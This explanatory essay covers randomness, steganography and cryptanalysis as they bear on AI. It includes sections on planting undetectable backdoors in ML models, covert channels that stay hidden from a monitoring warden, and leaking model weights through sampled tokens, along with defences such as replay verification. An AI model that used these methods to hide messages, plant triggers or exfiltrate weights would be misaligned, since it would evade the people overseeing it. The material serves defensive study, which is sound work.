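A linear congruential generator with modulus m = 2¹⁶ has its longest cycle, 65,536 numbers, with any of 2¹⁴ multipliers and 2¹⁵ increments, and it can start from any of 2¹⁶ values. If all three are chosen at random from these options, the sequence has 45 bits of entropy. An observer who can do the modular arithmetic can describe a full cycle with a short program and 45 bits, while one who can only count how often each number occurs needs 16 bits per number, or about a million bits in all.

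More computing time does not help an observer tell a secure generator's output from noise, as long as the time stays polynomial. Finzi and colleagues proved that the generator's n output bits have a time-bounded entropy between n − 2 − nε and n + c and an epiplexity of at most c + nε, where ε is the negligible advantage of the best feasible test and c is a constant. This means that the output, like a series of coin tosses, is almost entirely unpredictable to the observer and has almost no structure for it to learn. If the same observer is given the seed, however, it can compute every bit.

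More computing time never increases the sum of the two quantities, because an observer with more time can still use the old program and may find a better one. In this sense, the set of things an AI must treat as noise can shrink but not grow as its computing power increases, though the definition does not determine how fast it shrinks.

### Transformers that predict random numbers

Tao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict sequences from linear congruential generators, then tested them on multipliers and increments they had not seen. The transformers could predict these sequences for moduli up to 2³² when the modulus was the same as in training, and up to 2¹⁶ when the modulus was also new.

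The networks used the weakness visible in the 16-number cycle. If m is a power of two, the lowest binary digit repeats every two numbers, the next every four, and the k-th every 2ᵏ. A network can therefore copy the lowest k digits from the number 2ᵏ places back, after which the higher digits are easier to work out. Accuracy jumped each time the count of numbers the network had seen reached a power of two (2, 4, 8 and so on). For m = 2,048, a network with one layer and one attention head was enough.

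Tao and Barkeshli then tested networks on the permuted generators, whose scrambling is meant to remove this weakness. The networks had up to about 50 million parameters and trained on up to 5 billion tokens. They learned generators with states of up to 22 bits, and one network could learn several types at once. When an unscrambled generator released only the top bit of its 16-bit state, a network predicted the 256th bit correctly 95 percent of the time.

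As the state grew, the network needed to see more numbers before it reached 90 percent accuracy. It needed about ½√m, which is 128 for a 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit one. At 20 bits, a network trained from scratch predicted the 640th number correctly only 4 percent of the time after 75,000 steps. Training succeeded when it started from a network that had already learned a smaller generator. If the ½√m rule continued to hold, NumPy's 128-bit generator would require about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers, compared with 64 for the attack by Bouillaguet and others. That attack requires knowing the generator's multiplier, modulus and scrambling rule, whereas the transformers had to infer everything from examples.

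### AI as a codebreaker

These experiments understate what a current AI can do, because it can also write and run programs that carry out known attacks or look for new ones. In CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, five models each broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 of the full-strength ones (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the AES attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but still needs an impractical amount of chosen data.

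An AI may also be able to find a message but not try. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the prompts behind these discoveries, including one in which a researcher complained that the models "think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". A model that regards a string as unbreakable may treat it as noise even when it could find the pattern.

The underlying hard problems have withstood attack better than the schemes built on them. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find faults in eight published constructions. One was a commitment scheme, a kind of digital sealed envelope, that could be opened to reveal any message. In every case the fault lay one level above the problem that was supposed to make the scheme secure. In late November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie much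 of the newest cryptography. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one paper gave a new quantum attack that would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three supported the security of lattice encryption. But in a joint statement on 5 December, quoted by Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography the internet relies on.

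More computing power by itself helps little against a sound cipher. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys to try, so a million times more computing power makes up for only about 20 bits. A new method of attack can help far more, but only against the schemes it applies to. The table shows which sequences look random to increasingly powerful testers who don't have the key.

| Sequence | Frequency test | BigCrush | Best known attack | Unlimited computing |
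|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 16-number cycle, repeated | Looks random | Pattern found | Pattern found | Pattern found |
| NumPy's default generator | Looks random | Looks random | Pattern found | Pattern found |
| Long readable text encrypted with a secure generator | Looks random | Looks random | Looks random | Pattern found |
| Text XORed with equally many secret coin tosses | Looks random | Looks random | Looks random | Looks random |

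As AI improves, it can move sequences from the third row to the second by breaking generators that people had thought secure. It can never move a sequence out of the fourth row, so progress in AI makes no difference to a sender who can share enough coin tosses with the receiver in advance.

### The same bits from different origins

A test examines the shape of the data, and the same data can have different origins. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a ten-bit line x is a message or noise. By Bayes' rule,

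P(message | x) / P(noise | x) = [P(message) / P(noise)] × [P(x | message) / P(x | noise)]

If the sender encrypted the line with ten secret coin tosses, each of the 1,024 possible lines has a probability of 1/1,024 whether it is a message or noise. The last factor is then exactly 1, so the line doesn't change the inspector's opinion. In the earlier example, the robot became convinced that it was receiving an alarm because it knew the alarm code and the bits matched. If a secure generator replaces the coin tosses, the factor may differ from 1, but no feasible calculation can exploit the difference. A sender who imitates noise imperfectly leaves traces, although the inspector may need many lines to detect them.

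Someone can steer an AI with random noise by drawing several samples and keeping the one that works best. The golden ticket that made a robot better at picking up a cube was an ordinary vector of Gaussian noise, which the researchers chose because it worked best of six. Choosing one of six leaves at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of evidence that a test could detect, however long the vector is.

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example from number theory. A number n passes the Fermat test for primes if aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for randomly chosen values of a. Every prime passes for every a, and so does 561, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. But 561 passes for a different reason, which is that 2, 10 and 16, each one less than one of its factors, all divide 560. ARC worries that a predictive model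 might likewise predict reassuring camera images equally well whether people are safe or someone has tampered with the cameras.

Two things that pass the same test may still be distinguishable. The number 561 passes a test that primes pass, for example, but better tests separate it from them. No test of the bits can distinguish a message encrypted with coin tosses from static, so the inspector has to look at other evidence, such as who can write to the wire or the device that is supposed to generate the static.

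### Where a decoder could come from

The same mathematics implies that an encrypted message can steer an AI towards what it says only if some part of the AI can decode it. Suppose the sorting robot doesn't have the key, but an encrypted order to go left makes it choose the left bin more often than real static does. Then anyone could use the robot as a test to tell encrypted messages from static, by feeding it strings and watching which bin it picks. A secure cipher rules this out. If no feasible test has an advantage above ε, then replacing an encrypted "left" with an encrypted "right" changes the probability of the left bin by at most 2ε.

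A decoder can arise by accident. In the robot that sends parcels left for 512 lines and right for 512 others, the wiring is the decoder, and the sender can use a list of the robot's responses as a code book. But an inspector with a copy of the robot can use it to test whether lines that look random carry a message. If 20 such lines in a row all make the robot send parcels left, the odds against coincidence are about a million to one.

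A capable AI may also decode a message by reasoning, if the cipher is weak or the key appears elsewhere in its inputs. It can then report the hidden message, but it can also follow instructions that would have been noise to a weaker AI.

Someone could also install a decoder through training. A backdoored model contains a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if this rule enters training only through the labels on the examples, a defender can recover it. The training procedure turns labelled examples into a working copy of the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure. If no feasible procedure can learn the rule from labels, training cannot install it either.

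Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, one had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the results, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, accuracy on new lists was as follows, where guessing gives 50 percent:

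| Rule | Backdoored models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The models trained on the hard rule classified 82 to 87 percent of their training lists correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

The defender's main difficulty is obtaining examples of triggers. In another experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of a set of secret strings. A defender who searched for triggers with an existing tool did as well as one with perfect labels when there were one or two strings, but with ten strings, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Kaneko's proof also does not cover backdoors introduced by other routes, such as through the model's weights or the random numbers used in training.

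### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied those other routes in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing details that the bank has no reason to think matter, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

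They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. They proved two theorems:

- If one-way functions exist, then for any training procedure the company can add a backdoor that is undetectable to a bank that can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Examples of triggered applications do not help anyone without the key to make new ones.
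- If certain lattice problems are hard, then the company can plant a backdoor in models trained by one particular method, random Fourier features, that is undetectable even to a bank that has all the weights and training data. The company runs the method as agreed and tampers only with its random numbers.

In the second case, the decoder itself enters through a channel that the bank treats as noise. The bank could check every step of training and still miss it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them jointly so that one honest party is enough. This is the same principle as mixing in trusted bits.

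The first theorem gives no guarantee against a bank that inspects the weights. The second covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and anyone who sees one application before and after the change can learn how to trigger the backdoor in others. It is also unclear whether this backdoor would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the lattice construction, people without the key can efficiently find adversarial changes that work better than the company's, so the key gives the company no special power.

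Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for some deep networks, in which even unlimited computing power barely helps to detect the backdoor. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the input must consist of whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly find such pairs of inputs.

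An inspector with unlimited computing power could find pairs of different inputs that look alike to the network, but this would not prove that it has a backdoor, because honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the inspector's advantage in distinguishing backdoored networks from honestly trained ones is at most about √(m/n), or roughly 0.1 with hundredfold compression. The result is also narrower than the loan example, because this backdoor makes different inputs look alike to the network but does not let its owner choose any output.

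### Removing backdoors without detecting them

Washing one's hands removes germs whether or not any are there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this analogy, which they credit to Or Zamir, for a defence that does not depend on detection. It builds on an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u and has P calculate

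(x + u) + (y − u)

in three separate additions. Each addition now has random-looking inputs, so all three are right about 0.85³ = 61 percent of the time, even if P always fails on x + y itself. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer. After 101 repetitions, it is right about 99 percent of the time.

The method also works against a backdoor, because the sender's chosen input never reaches the model directly. The model receives only random inputs, on which it must be accurate or the buyer would notice. The user then reconstructs the answer for the original input from the model's answers to the random ones.

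This reconstruction is possible only if the correct answers at different inputs are related in a known way, as they are in addition. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their defence works when the correct answers lie close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. This assumption is about the task, so the model may be arbitrarily malicious. They also showed that no such defence can work for every task.

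Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, requires less of the task but gives less protection. It assumes the model is right about most inputs near the one in question. A company that wants to control the decision on one application can corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs around it while barely changing its overall accuracy.

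## How much can be hidden before statistics reveal it

No test can detect an encrypted message that replaces fair coin tosses, but senders can't always replace the noise. Some can only add a faint signal to static from a source they don't control, or change a few pixels of a photograph whose statistics they know imperfectly. The altered data then differ slightly from unaltered data, and the difference becomes easier to detect as data accumulate. Information theorists have worked out how long a message can be before someone notices.

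### The prisoners' problem

The standard setting for this problem comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984), in which two prisoners want to plan an escape while a warden reads every letter between them. In the usual version, the warden stops the letters on seeing anything in code, so encryption alone doesn't help. The prisoners need steganography, which hides the existence of a message in ordinary-looking data. Detecting such hidden messages is called steganalysis.

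Simmons's prisoners hide their messages in check bits. Each letter carries r secret check bits to show that the warden didn't forge it, and a forger has a one in 2ʳ chance of guessing them. The prisoners can use some of these bits for a hidden message if they accept weaker protection against forgery. If 12 of 20 check bits carry a message, a forger's chance rises from about one in a million to one in 256, while the text of the letter stays the same. Simmons writes in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that detecting this channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

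### A limit on every detector

Let α be the probability that a warden raises a false alarm when the data are innocent, and β the probability that the warden misses a message when there is one. The sum α + β is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for a warden who raises the alarm at random without looking at the data.

Christian Cachin proposed in 1998 to measure the security of steganography by relative entropy. If innocent data have the distribution C and message-bearing data the distribution S, a scheme is ε-secure when

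D(C‖S) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure when ε is zero. The warden computes the alarm from the data, so by the data-processing inequality the alarm cannot separate the two cases better than the data do:

α ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε

The natural logarithms mean that ε is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Suppose ε is 0.02 nats. A warden who never raises a false alarm then misses at least 98 percent of messages, and one who accepts false alarms on 5 percent of innocent data catches at most 11 percent of messages. At 2 nats, the same warden might catch 90 percent. A simpler consequence, which follows from Pinsker's inequality, is

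α + β ≥ 1 − √(ε/2)

which gives 0.9 for 0.02 nats.

This bound holds even for a warden with unlimited computing power, so it is stronger than a guarantee against feasible tests. But computing ε requires knowing both distributions, and nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs.

### The square-root law

Suppose the robot's static now consists of sensor readings that follow a normal distribution with variance σ². The sender can't write the readings but can add a signal with average power P, meaning that the mean square of the added values is P. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, worked out how much such a sender can hide. The sender and receiver share a secret list of signals that look like noise, one for each possible message. To a warden without the list, the readings still follow a normal distribution,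 but with variance σ² + P. Over n readings, the warden's evidence is

(n/2) [ln(1 + P/σ²) − P/(σ² + P)] ≈ nP²/(4σ⁴) nats

By Shannon's formula for Gaussian noise, the receiver can obtain a message of up to

(n/2) ln(1 + P/σ²) ≈ nP/(2σ²) nats

Halving the power halves the message but quarters the evidence, so it pays to send faintly for a long time. If the sender can afford evidence of δ nats in total, the power must be P = 2σ²√(δ/n). Substituting this into the second formula gives a message of

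√(δn) nats, or √(δn)/ln 2 bits

With a budget of 0.02 nats, the sender can hide the following:

| Readings | Signal power as a share of the noise | Hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28% | 20 bits |
| 1 million | 0.028% | 204 bits |
| 100 million | 0.0028% | 2,040 bits |

A hundred times as many readings allow a message only ten times as long. The reason is clear if the warden adds up the power of all the readings. Over a million readings of pure static, the total is about 1,000,000σ², with a standard deviation of 1,414σ². The sender adds 283σ², a fifth of a standard deviation, which is easy to mistake for chance. If the sender kept the same power per reading for 100 million readings, the signal would add two standard deviations, and the evidence would be 2 nats.

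Bash and colleagues proved that a warden who knows σ² can hold the sender to the square-root limit by measuring only the total power. If the message length grows faster than √n, either the warden eventually becomes almost certain to detect the message or the receiver cannot decode it reliably. The limit applies to everything the sender ever transmits, because each message adds to the warden's evidence. The hidden channel therefore has a capacity of zero bits per reading, but it can carry a message of any length given enough readings.

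If the warden and the receiver have different noise levels, the length of the message that can be hidden is multiplied by σ_w²/σ_b², where σ_w² is the warden's noise variance and σ_b² is the receiver's. If the warden's noise variance is four times the receiver's, the message can be four times as long.

### The shared secret

The receiver usually needs to know something the warden doesn't. If both get the same data and the list of signals is public, the warden can decode the message just as the receiver does. The secret doesn't have to be the whole list. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme in which the sender and receiver secretly choose about √n of the n readings, and the sender transmits only during those. The sender also scrambles the signal with a second secret string, so the warden cannot recognise the structure of its error-correcting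 code.

Specifying 1,000 random positions among a million readings takes about 11,400 bits, and the second string takes another 1,000, so the secret is much longer than the message. Later schemes need only about √n secret bits, or none if the warden's data are noisier than the receiver's. The two parties have to agree on the secret beforehand. Bash and colleagues point out that using public-key methods on the monitored channel would reveal that they intend to communicate.

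### The same law in images

Andrew Ker and others found a matching law for images. If the sender changes a small fraction q of an image's n pixels, the evidence grows roughly as nq². To keep the evidence constant, q must shrink as 1/√n, so the number of safe changes grows as √n. An image with four times as many pixels therefore allows only twice as many changes. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports tests of three hiding methods against four detectors, and the results closely followed this pattern.

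Both laws have the same mathematical source. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero when two distributions are identical. Near this smooth minimum, it rises with the square of the difference between them. The message in an image can be slightly longer, about √n log n bits, because the choice of which pixels to change also carries information. With seven pixels, a sender who changes at most one has eight options. A code invented by Richard Hamming uses these options to deliver any three bits, whatever the pixels were originally. This works because the image reaches the receiver intact, whereas a sender who hides in noise has to use the gain to correct errors.

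The square-root law doesn't always hold when the detector is a neural network. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) simulated a sender who spreads a message over a collection of images, using a detector to decide how much to put in each. They adjusted the message's length to keep the warden's average error rate at 20 percent. When the sender and the warden used the same detector, the length grew as n to the power of 0.77 to 0.85, where n is the number of images. Going from 16 images to 4,096 made the message about 70 to 110 times as long, compared with 16 times under a square-root law.

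The sender gained this advantage because the detector hardly reacted to some images even when they were full of hidden data, and a larger collection contains more such images. Ker's version of the law for senders who adapt to an image's content excludes space that can be filled with so little effect on the detector.

### When the law fails

The amount a sender can hide may grow much faster or much slower than √n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns against treating the square-root law as universal, because some well-known schemes hide messages whose length grows in proportion to n. *Covert Communication over Classical-Quantum Channels* (Sheikholeslami, Bash and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes six cases, ranging from no hidden communication to a constant rate. For instance, hiding is impossible on a wire that always reads 0 when idle, because a single 1 proves that someone is sending.

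The most important exception is a sender who can reproduce the innocent distribution exactly. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) shows that a sender can hide a message at a constant rate whenever some mixture of signals gives the warden the same distribution as silence. Suppose a wire delivers a fair random bit when the sender is silent, and otherwise delivers the sender's bit, flipped one time in ten. If the sender transmits encrypted bits, the wire still delivers fair random bits. The hidden message can then use the wire's full capacity of 0.531 bits per bit sent, and the warden gains no evidence however long the transmission lasts. This is impossible with Gaussian static, because any signal raises the variance above its level during silence.

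The square-root law offers no protection against a sender who writes the robot's whole line of static, because that sender can imitate coin tosses perfectly. The law restricts only senders who add to noise from elsewhere or imitate it imperfectly. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) explains how exact imitation would work for images. A sender who knew the distribution of images could treat the message as a compressed file and decompress it into a typical image, and the receiver would compress the image to recover the message. Nobody can do this exactly for photographs, though a generative model does compute the distribution of its own outputs. A sender can also improve an imperfect imitation by studying more innocent data, and Bash and colleagues report that this can be enough to hide more than the law allows.

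ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, asked which channels let a sender imitate silence exactly. Suppose the warden receives one bit per use, and silence and each signal have their own probability of producing a 1. The sender can imitate silence if silence's probability lies between the lowest and highest probabilities of the signals. If two signals have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and silence has 0.5, an equal mix of the two signals looks like silence and can carry 0.278 bits per use to a receiver who gets the same bits as the warden. If silence has a probability of only 0.1, no mix of these signals works. A second, cooperating sender makes imitation easier because pairs of signals offer more combinations.

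The sender can also keep up a constant rate if the warden is unsure of the noise level. Suppose the variance of the static is equally likely to be anything from 1.0 to 1.1, and the sender raises it by 0.01. If the receiver's noise has a variance of 1, the sender can transmit about 7,200 bits per million readings. With more readings, the warden can measure the total variance more precisely, but nine times in ten that total could also occur without a signal, so α + β never falls below 0.9. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) found that such a sender can keep up a constant rate at a low risk of detection, but that the rate falls to zero as the tolerated risk does.

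The warden can remove the uncertainty by measuring the noise when nobody is sending. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), this fails if the noise keeps changing, for example when a jammer varies its power at random. An engineer can therefore limit the sender to the square-root law by recording a steady sensor's static before the robot goes into use, but this may not work for a sensor that drifts unpredictably.

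The table compares the three situations at a similar risk of detection, with α + β at least 0.9 in each.

| Situation | Message in 1 million uses | Message in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian static at a known level | 204 bits | 2,040 bits |
| Variance somewhere from 1.0 to 1.1 | 7,200 bits | 720,000 bits |
| Exact imitation on the wire that flips one bit in ten | 531,000 bits | 53 million bits |

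Hiding beneath another signal helps less than one might expect. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, studied a faint signal that travels along with a public broadcast. They gave the warden every piece of information a warden could physically obtain, including the broadcast's format, timing and calibration data. The warden subtracts the best estimate of the broadcast and tests what remains, which consists of receiver noise with variance σ_W² and estimation error with variance σ_e². The longest hidden message is then about

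(σ_W² + σ_e²)/(σ_B² ln 2) × √(δn) bits

where σ_B² is the receiver's noise variance. If the estimation error adds half as much variance as the warden's own noise, the 204 bits become 306. Only the part of the broadcast that the warden cannot predict provides cover, however loud the rest is. The result requires the warden to know how much variance remains after the subtraction, since otherwise the sender may achieve a constant rate.

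### An AI as its own warden

An AI that inspects its own inputs for hidden messages is both the warden and the receiver. One part of it checks the input for patterns, and another turns the input into an action. Both parts get the same data, but one may be more sensitive to it than the other. Researchers derived these limits for radio and images, but the same mathematics applies here.

By the data-processing inequality, steering leaves at least as much evidence in the input as in the actions. Suppose the robot uses static to decide where open parcels go, sending half of them left, and the sender wants 60 percent to go left. Each parcel then gives 0.0204 nats of evidence, which already exceeds a budget of 0.02. A smaller shift of s in the chance of "left" adds about 2s² nats of evidence per parcel. To stay within the budget for n parcels, the sender can shift the chance by at most 0.1/√n, which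 redirects about 0.1√n parcels in total. Steering towards one bin therefore also follows a square-root law, with about 10 parcels redirected out of 10,000, or 100 out of a million.

The law applies only if the sender's aim produces a bias that the checker could recognise. Suppose a thief knows which parcels contain jewellery, and the robot doesn't. The thief can send those parcels right and slightly more of the others left, so that every parcel still seems to have an even chance of either bin. If the thief writes the whole line of static, the input and the sequence of bins are both statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. The thief controls every open parcel, but a checker can detect this only by comparing the bins with the parcels' contents.

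Steering can also escape notice if the responder is sensitive to a pattern the checker doesn't look for. In the linear network described earlier, with 10,000 inputs and weights of +0.1 or −0.1, the output shifts by 10 when the sender changes every input by 0.01 to match the sign of its weight. If each input also carries static with a standard deviation of 1, the output fluctuates with a standard deviation of 10. The sender's shift then raises the chance of a positive output, which sends an open parcel left, from 50 to 84 percent.

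A checker that knows the weights gets 0.5 nats of evidence from each such line. A checker that measures only total power gets 0.000025 nats per line, so it would need 800 lines to accumulate 0.02 nats. If it instead adds the lines together, input by input, before measuring the power, static partly cancels while a repeated pattern builds up. It then needs only 28 lines if the sender always pushes in the same direction.

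Knowing the responder therefore helps a checker a great deal. Wang and colleagues point out that when the warden and the receiver get the same data, hiding is impossible without a secret key. Inside an AI, the responder's weights can serve as the key because they determine which patterns affect it, so a checker that can run a copy of the responder also has the key.

How much can be hidden also depends on the checker's memory. If a million readings arrive in 100 batches and the checker starts over with each batch, the sender can use 0.02 nats every time. The total message is then 2,040 bits instead of 204, and it grows in proportion to the number of batches. An AI that starts every conversation with no record of earlier ones has this weakness, unless something outside it keeps the record.

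Experiments with images suggest that the checker should differ from the detector the sender used to prepare the message. Dworetzky and Fridrich tested senders who used one detector to hide their messages while the warden used another. One sender relied on an older type of classifier and completely filled the images that seemed safest. This sender's message grew only as n to the power of 0.13 to 0.40 against neural networks, compared with 0.72 against the same classifier. A warden with the older classifier even gained slightly when this kind of sender used a better detector, so the warden's detector does not have to be superior. However, some pairs of neural networks behaved so similarly that a more cautious sender lost almost nothing. If an AI uses the same network to check and to respond, a sender with a copy of it could tune a signal against both functions at once. A separate checker may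 therefore help, but training a second network does not guarantee that it will detect different things.

Steering soon becomes detectable if the checker knows the noise level, remembers earlier inputs, can run the responder, and knows which outcomes a sender might want. But it can go undetected indefinitely if the sender imitates the noise exactly and wants outcomes that look random to the checker. Better statistical tests don't help in that case, so the checker has to interfere with the channel instead.

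### Wardens who alter the data

An active warden changes the data as well as inspecting them, and so can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. American postal censors did this during the Second World War by deleting the X's that lovers put in letters, moving the hands of watches and replacing loose stamps. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and received the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The hidden message evidently depended on the exact wording, which the censor had changed while keeping the apparent meaning.

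The effect of such changes depends on how much the warden alters. A sender who writes a line of fair-looking bits can transmit 1 bit per position to a receiver who gets them intact. If the warden flips each bit at random with the following probability, the capacity falls:

| Chance that the warden flips a bit | Capacity per bit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.531 bits |
| 25% | 0.189 bits |
| 50% | 0 |

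Flipping half the bits at random is the same as mixing them with trusted coin tosses. With Gaussian static, a warden can inspect the readings and then add noise with nine times the variance of the readings, which cuts the 204-bit message to about 20 bits.

A prepared sender can use an error-correcting code to get a message through small changes. If one-way functions exist, some schemes can hide messages from every feasible test and still protect them from a warden who may make only limited changes. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* analyses the trade-off between the length of a message, the changes it can survive and the changes it makes to the original data. When the data are bits and the sender and the warden may each flip only a limited share of them, the sender can imitate innocent data exactly, and so be undetectable, without losing any capacity.

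An active warden can alter data only so far before damaging its legitimate uses. A censor who completely rewrote every telegram would stop the ordinary messages along with the hidden ones. If an AI uses an input only as noise, its designer can replace that input with fresh random numbers and lose nothing. But when the static is part of a photograph, the designer can't remove all of it without removing detail that the robot needs to read the label. The designer can blur the image or add noise only until the robot starts to misread labels, and a sender can still use whatever survives.

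## Leaking information through outputs that look random

Hidden messages can also travel outwards. Many systems make random choices while producing outputs, and outsiders usually treat those choices as noise. Someone who controls the choices, such as an intruder on the server, can use them to pass a message to someone outside. The message can't contain more information than the random choices it replaces, which gives the defender one advantage.

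### Subliminal channels

Simmons, who posed the prisoners' problem, came to it through arms control. Under a treaty banning nuclear tests, one country might run a monitoring station on another's soil. The station's owner wants messages that nobody can forge, and the host country wants to check that they contain only the agreed measurements. The prisoners' trick of reusing secret check bits weakens the protection against forgery. Simmons then found that digital signatures can carry a hidden message without weakening that protection.

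A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the public values are a prime p, a base ω and k = ωᵘ mod p, where u is the secret key. To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh random number r that has no factor in common with p − 1, computes x = ωʳ mod p, and solves

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

for y. The signature is the pair (x, y), and anyone can check that ωᵐ = kˣxʸ (mod p).

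This check works for any suitable r, so it cannot show whether r was random. The signer can therefore use a hidden message as r, and a receiver who knows u can recover it by solving the same equation for r. For example, let p = 23, ω = 5 and u = 7. A signer who wants to hide the number 3 signs the message 9 with the pair (10, 9), which passes the check. The receiver computes 9 − 7 × 10 = −61 and finds that r is 3, because 9 × 3 and −61 both leave a remainder of 5 after division by 22.

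The message and the two parts of the signature are about equally long. A third of the transmitted bits carry the open message, another third protect against forgery, and Simmons used the remaining third for the hidden message. However, the receiver needs the signer's secret key to read the hidden message, and so could forge signatures. In *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*, Simmons (1994) found a similar channel in a signature scheme that the US standards agency had proposed in 1991. That scheme also has channels that carry much less but don't require sharing the key.

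### Entropy as a cap on leakage

Let M be the hidden message, Y the output, and K a secret that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand, independently of M. If the receiver can always recover M from Y and K, then

H(M) = I(M;Y|K) ≤ H(Y|K) ≤ H(Y)

The message therefore can't have more entropy than the output. If the sender also has to imitate honest outputs exactly, the limit is the entropy of honest outputs. In the example with p = 23, only ten values of r share no factor with 22, so one signature can hide at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

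A system that makes no random choices leaves no room for hidden information in its outputs. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) uses this fact to show that no altered program can leak secrets undetectably through deterministic encryption. The protection requires someone who can repeat the computation, because an observer who can't repeat it can't tell which output is correct.

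A sender can also hide information in a language model's output, because the model usually chooses each token at random. Secure steganography can use nearly all of the entropy in that choice. The model that gave "left" a probability of 0.60, "right" 0.39 and "return" 0.01 has an entropy of 1.04 bits. If it gave one option a probability of 0.999 and another the remaining 0.001, the entropy would be only 0.011 bits.

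Much of the research on this problem concerns theft of a model's weights. A company can close many routes out of its servers, but it has to let replies to customers through.

### Replay verification

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed a way to take away most of the entropy a sender could use. A language model's choice of tokens looks random to a customer, but anyone who has the sampler's seed, the prompt and the model can predict almost all of it. The scheme works as follows:

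1. The system commits to a seed for each request, and logs it with the prompt, the reply and the exact version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample of these records.
3. The trusted server runs the model on each recorded prompt and reply, and uses the seed to work out which token the sampler should have chosen at each position.
4. It compares these tokens with the ones in the reply.

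The trusted server checks each position using the recorded reply up to that point, so one mismatch does not affect later checks. It can also process all positions at once, which makes checking a reply several times faster than generating it.

Repeating the calculation may not reveal a changed token, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the additions. To three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A server may add in a different order when it handles a different number of requests at once. If two tokens are nearly tied, the resulting tiny difference can change which one the sampler picks.

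The verifier therefore has to accept any token that honest rounding could plausibly have produced. If Aₜ is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, a sender who stays within these sets can convey at most

Σ log₂ |Aₜ| bits

A position with only one acceptable token adds nothing to this sum. If 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the limit is 0.02 bits per token.

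Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on replies to 500 prompts from real chats. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, the information that could leak fell below 0.5 percent of the maximum, while the verifier wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of honest tokens. The maximum is 17.2 bits per token for this model's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so less than 0.09 bits per token could leak. If a company sends out 1,000 GB a day, less than 5 GB of that could carry stolen data, and stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

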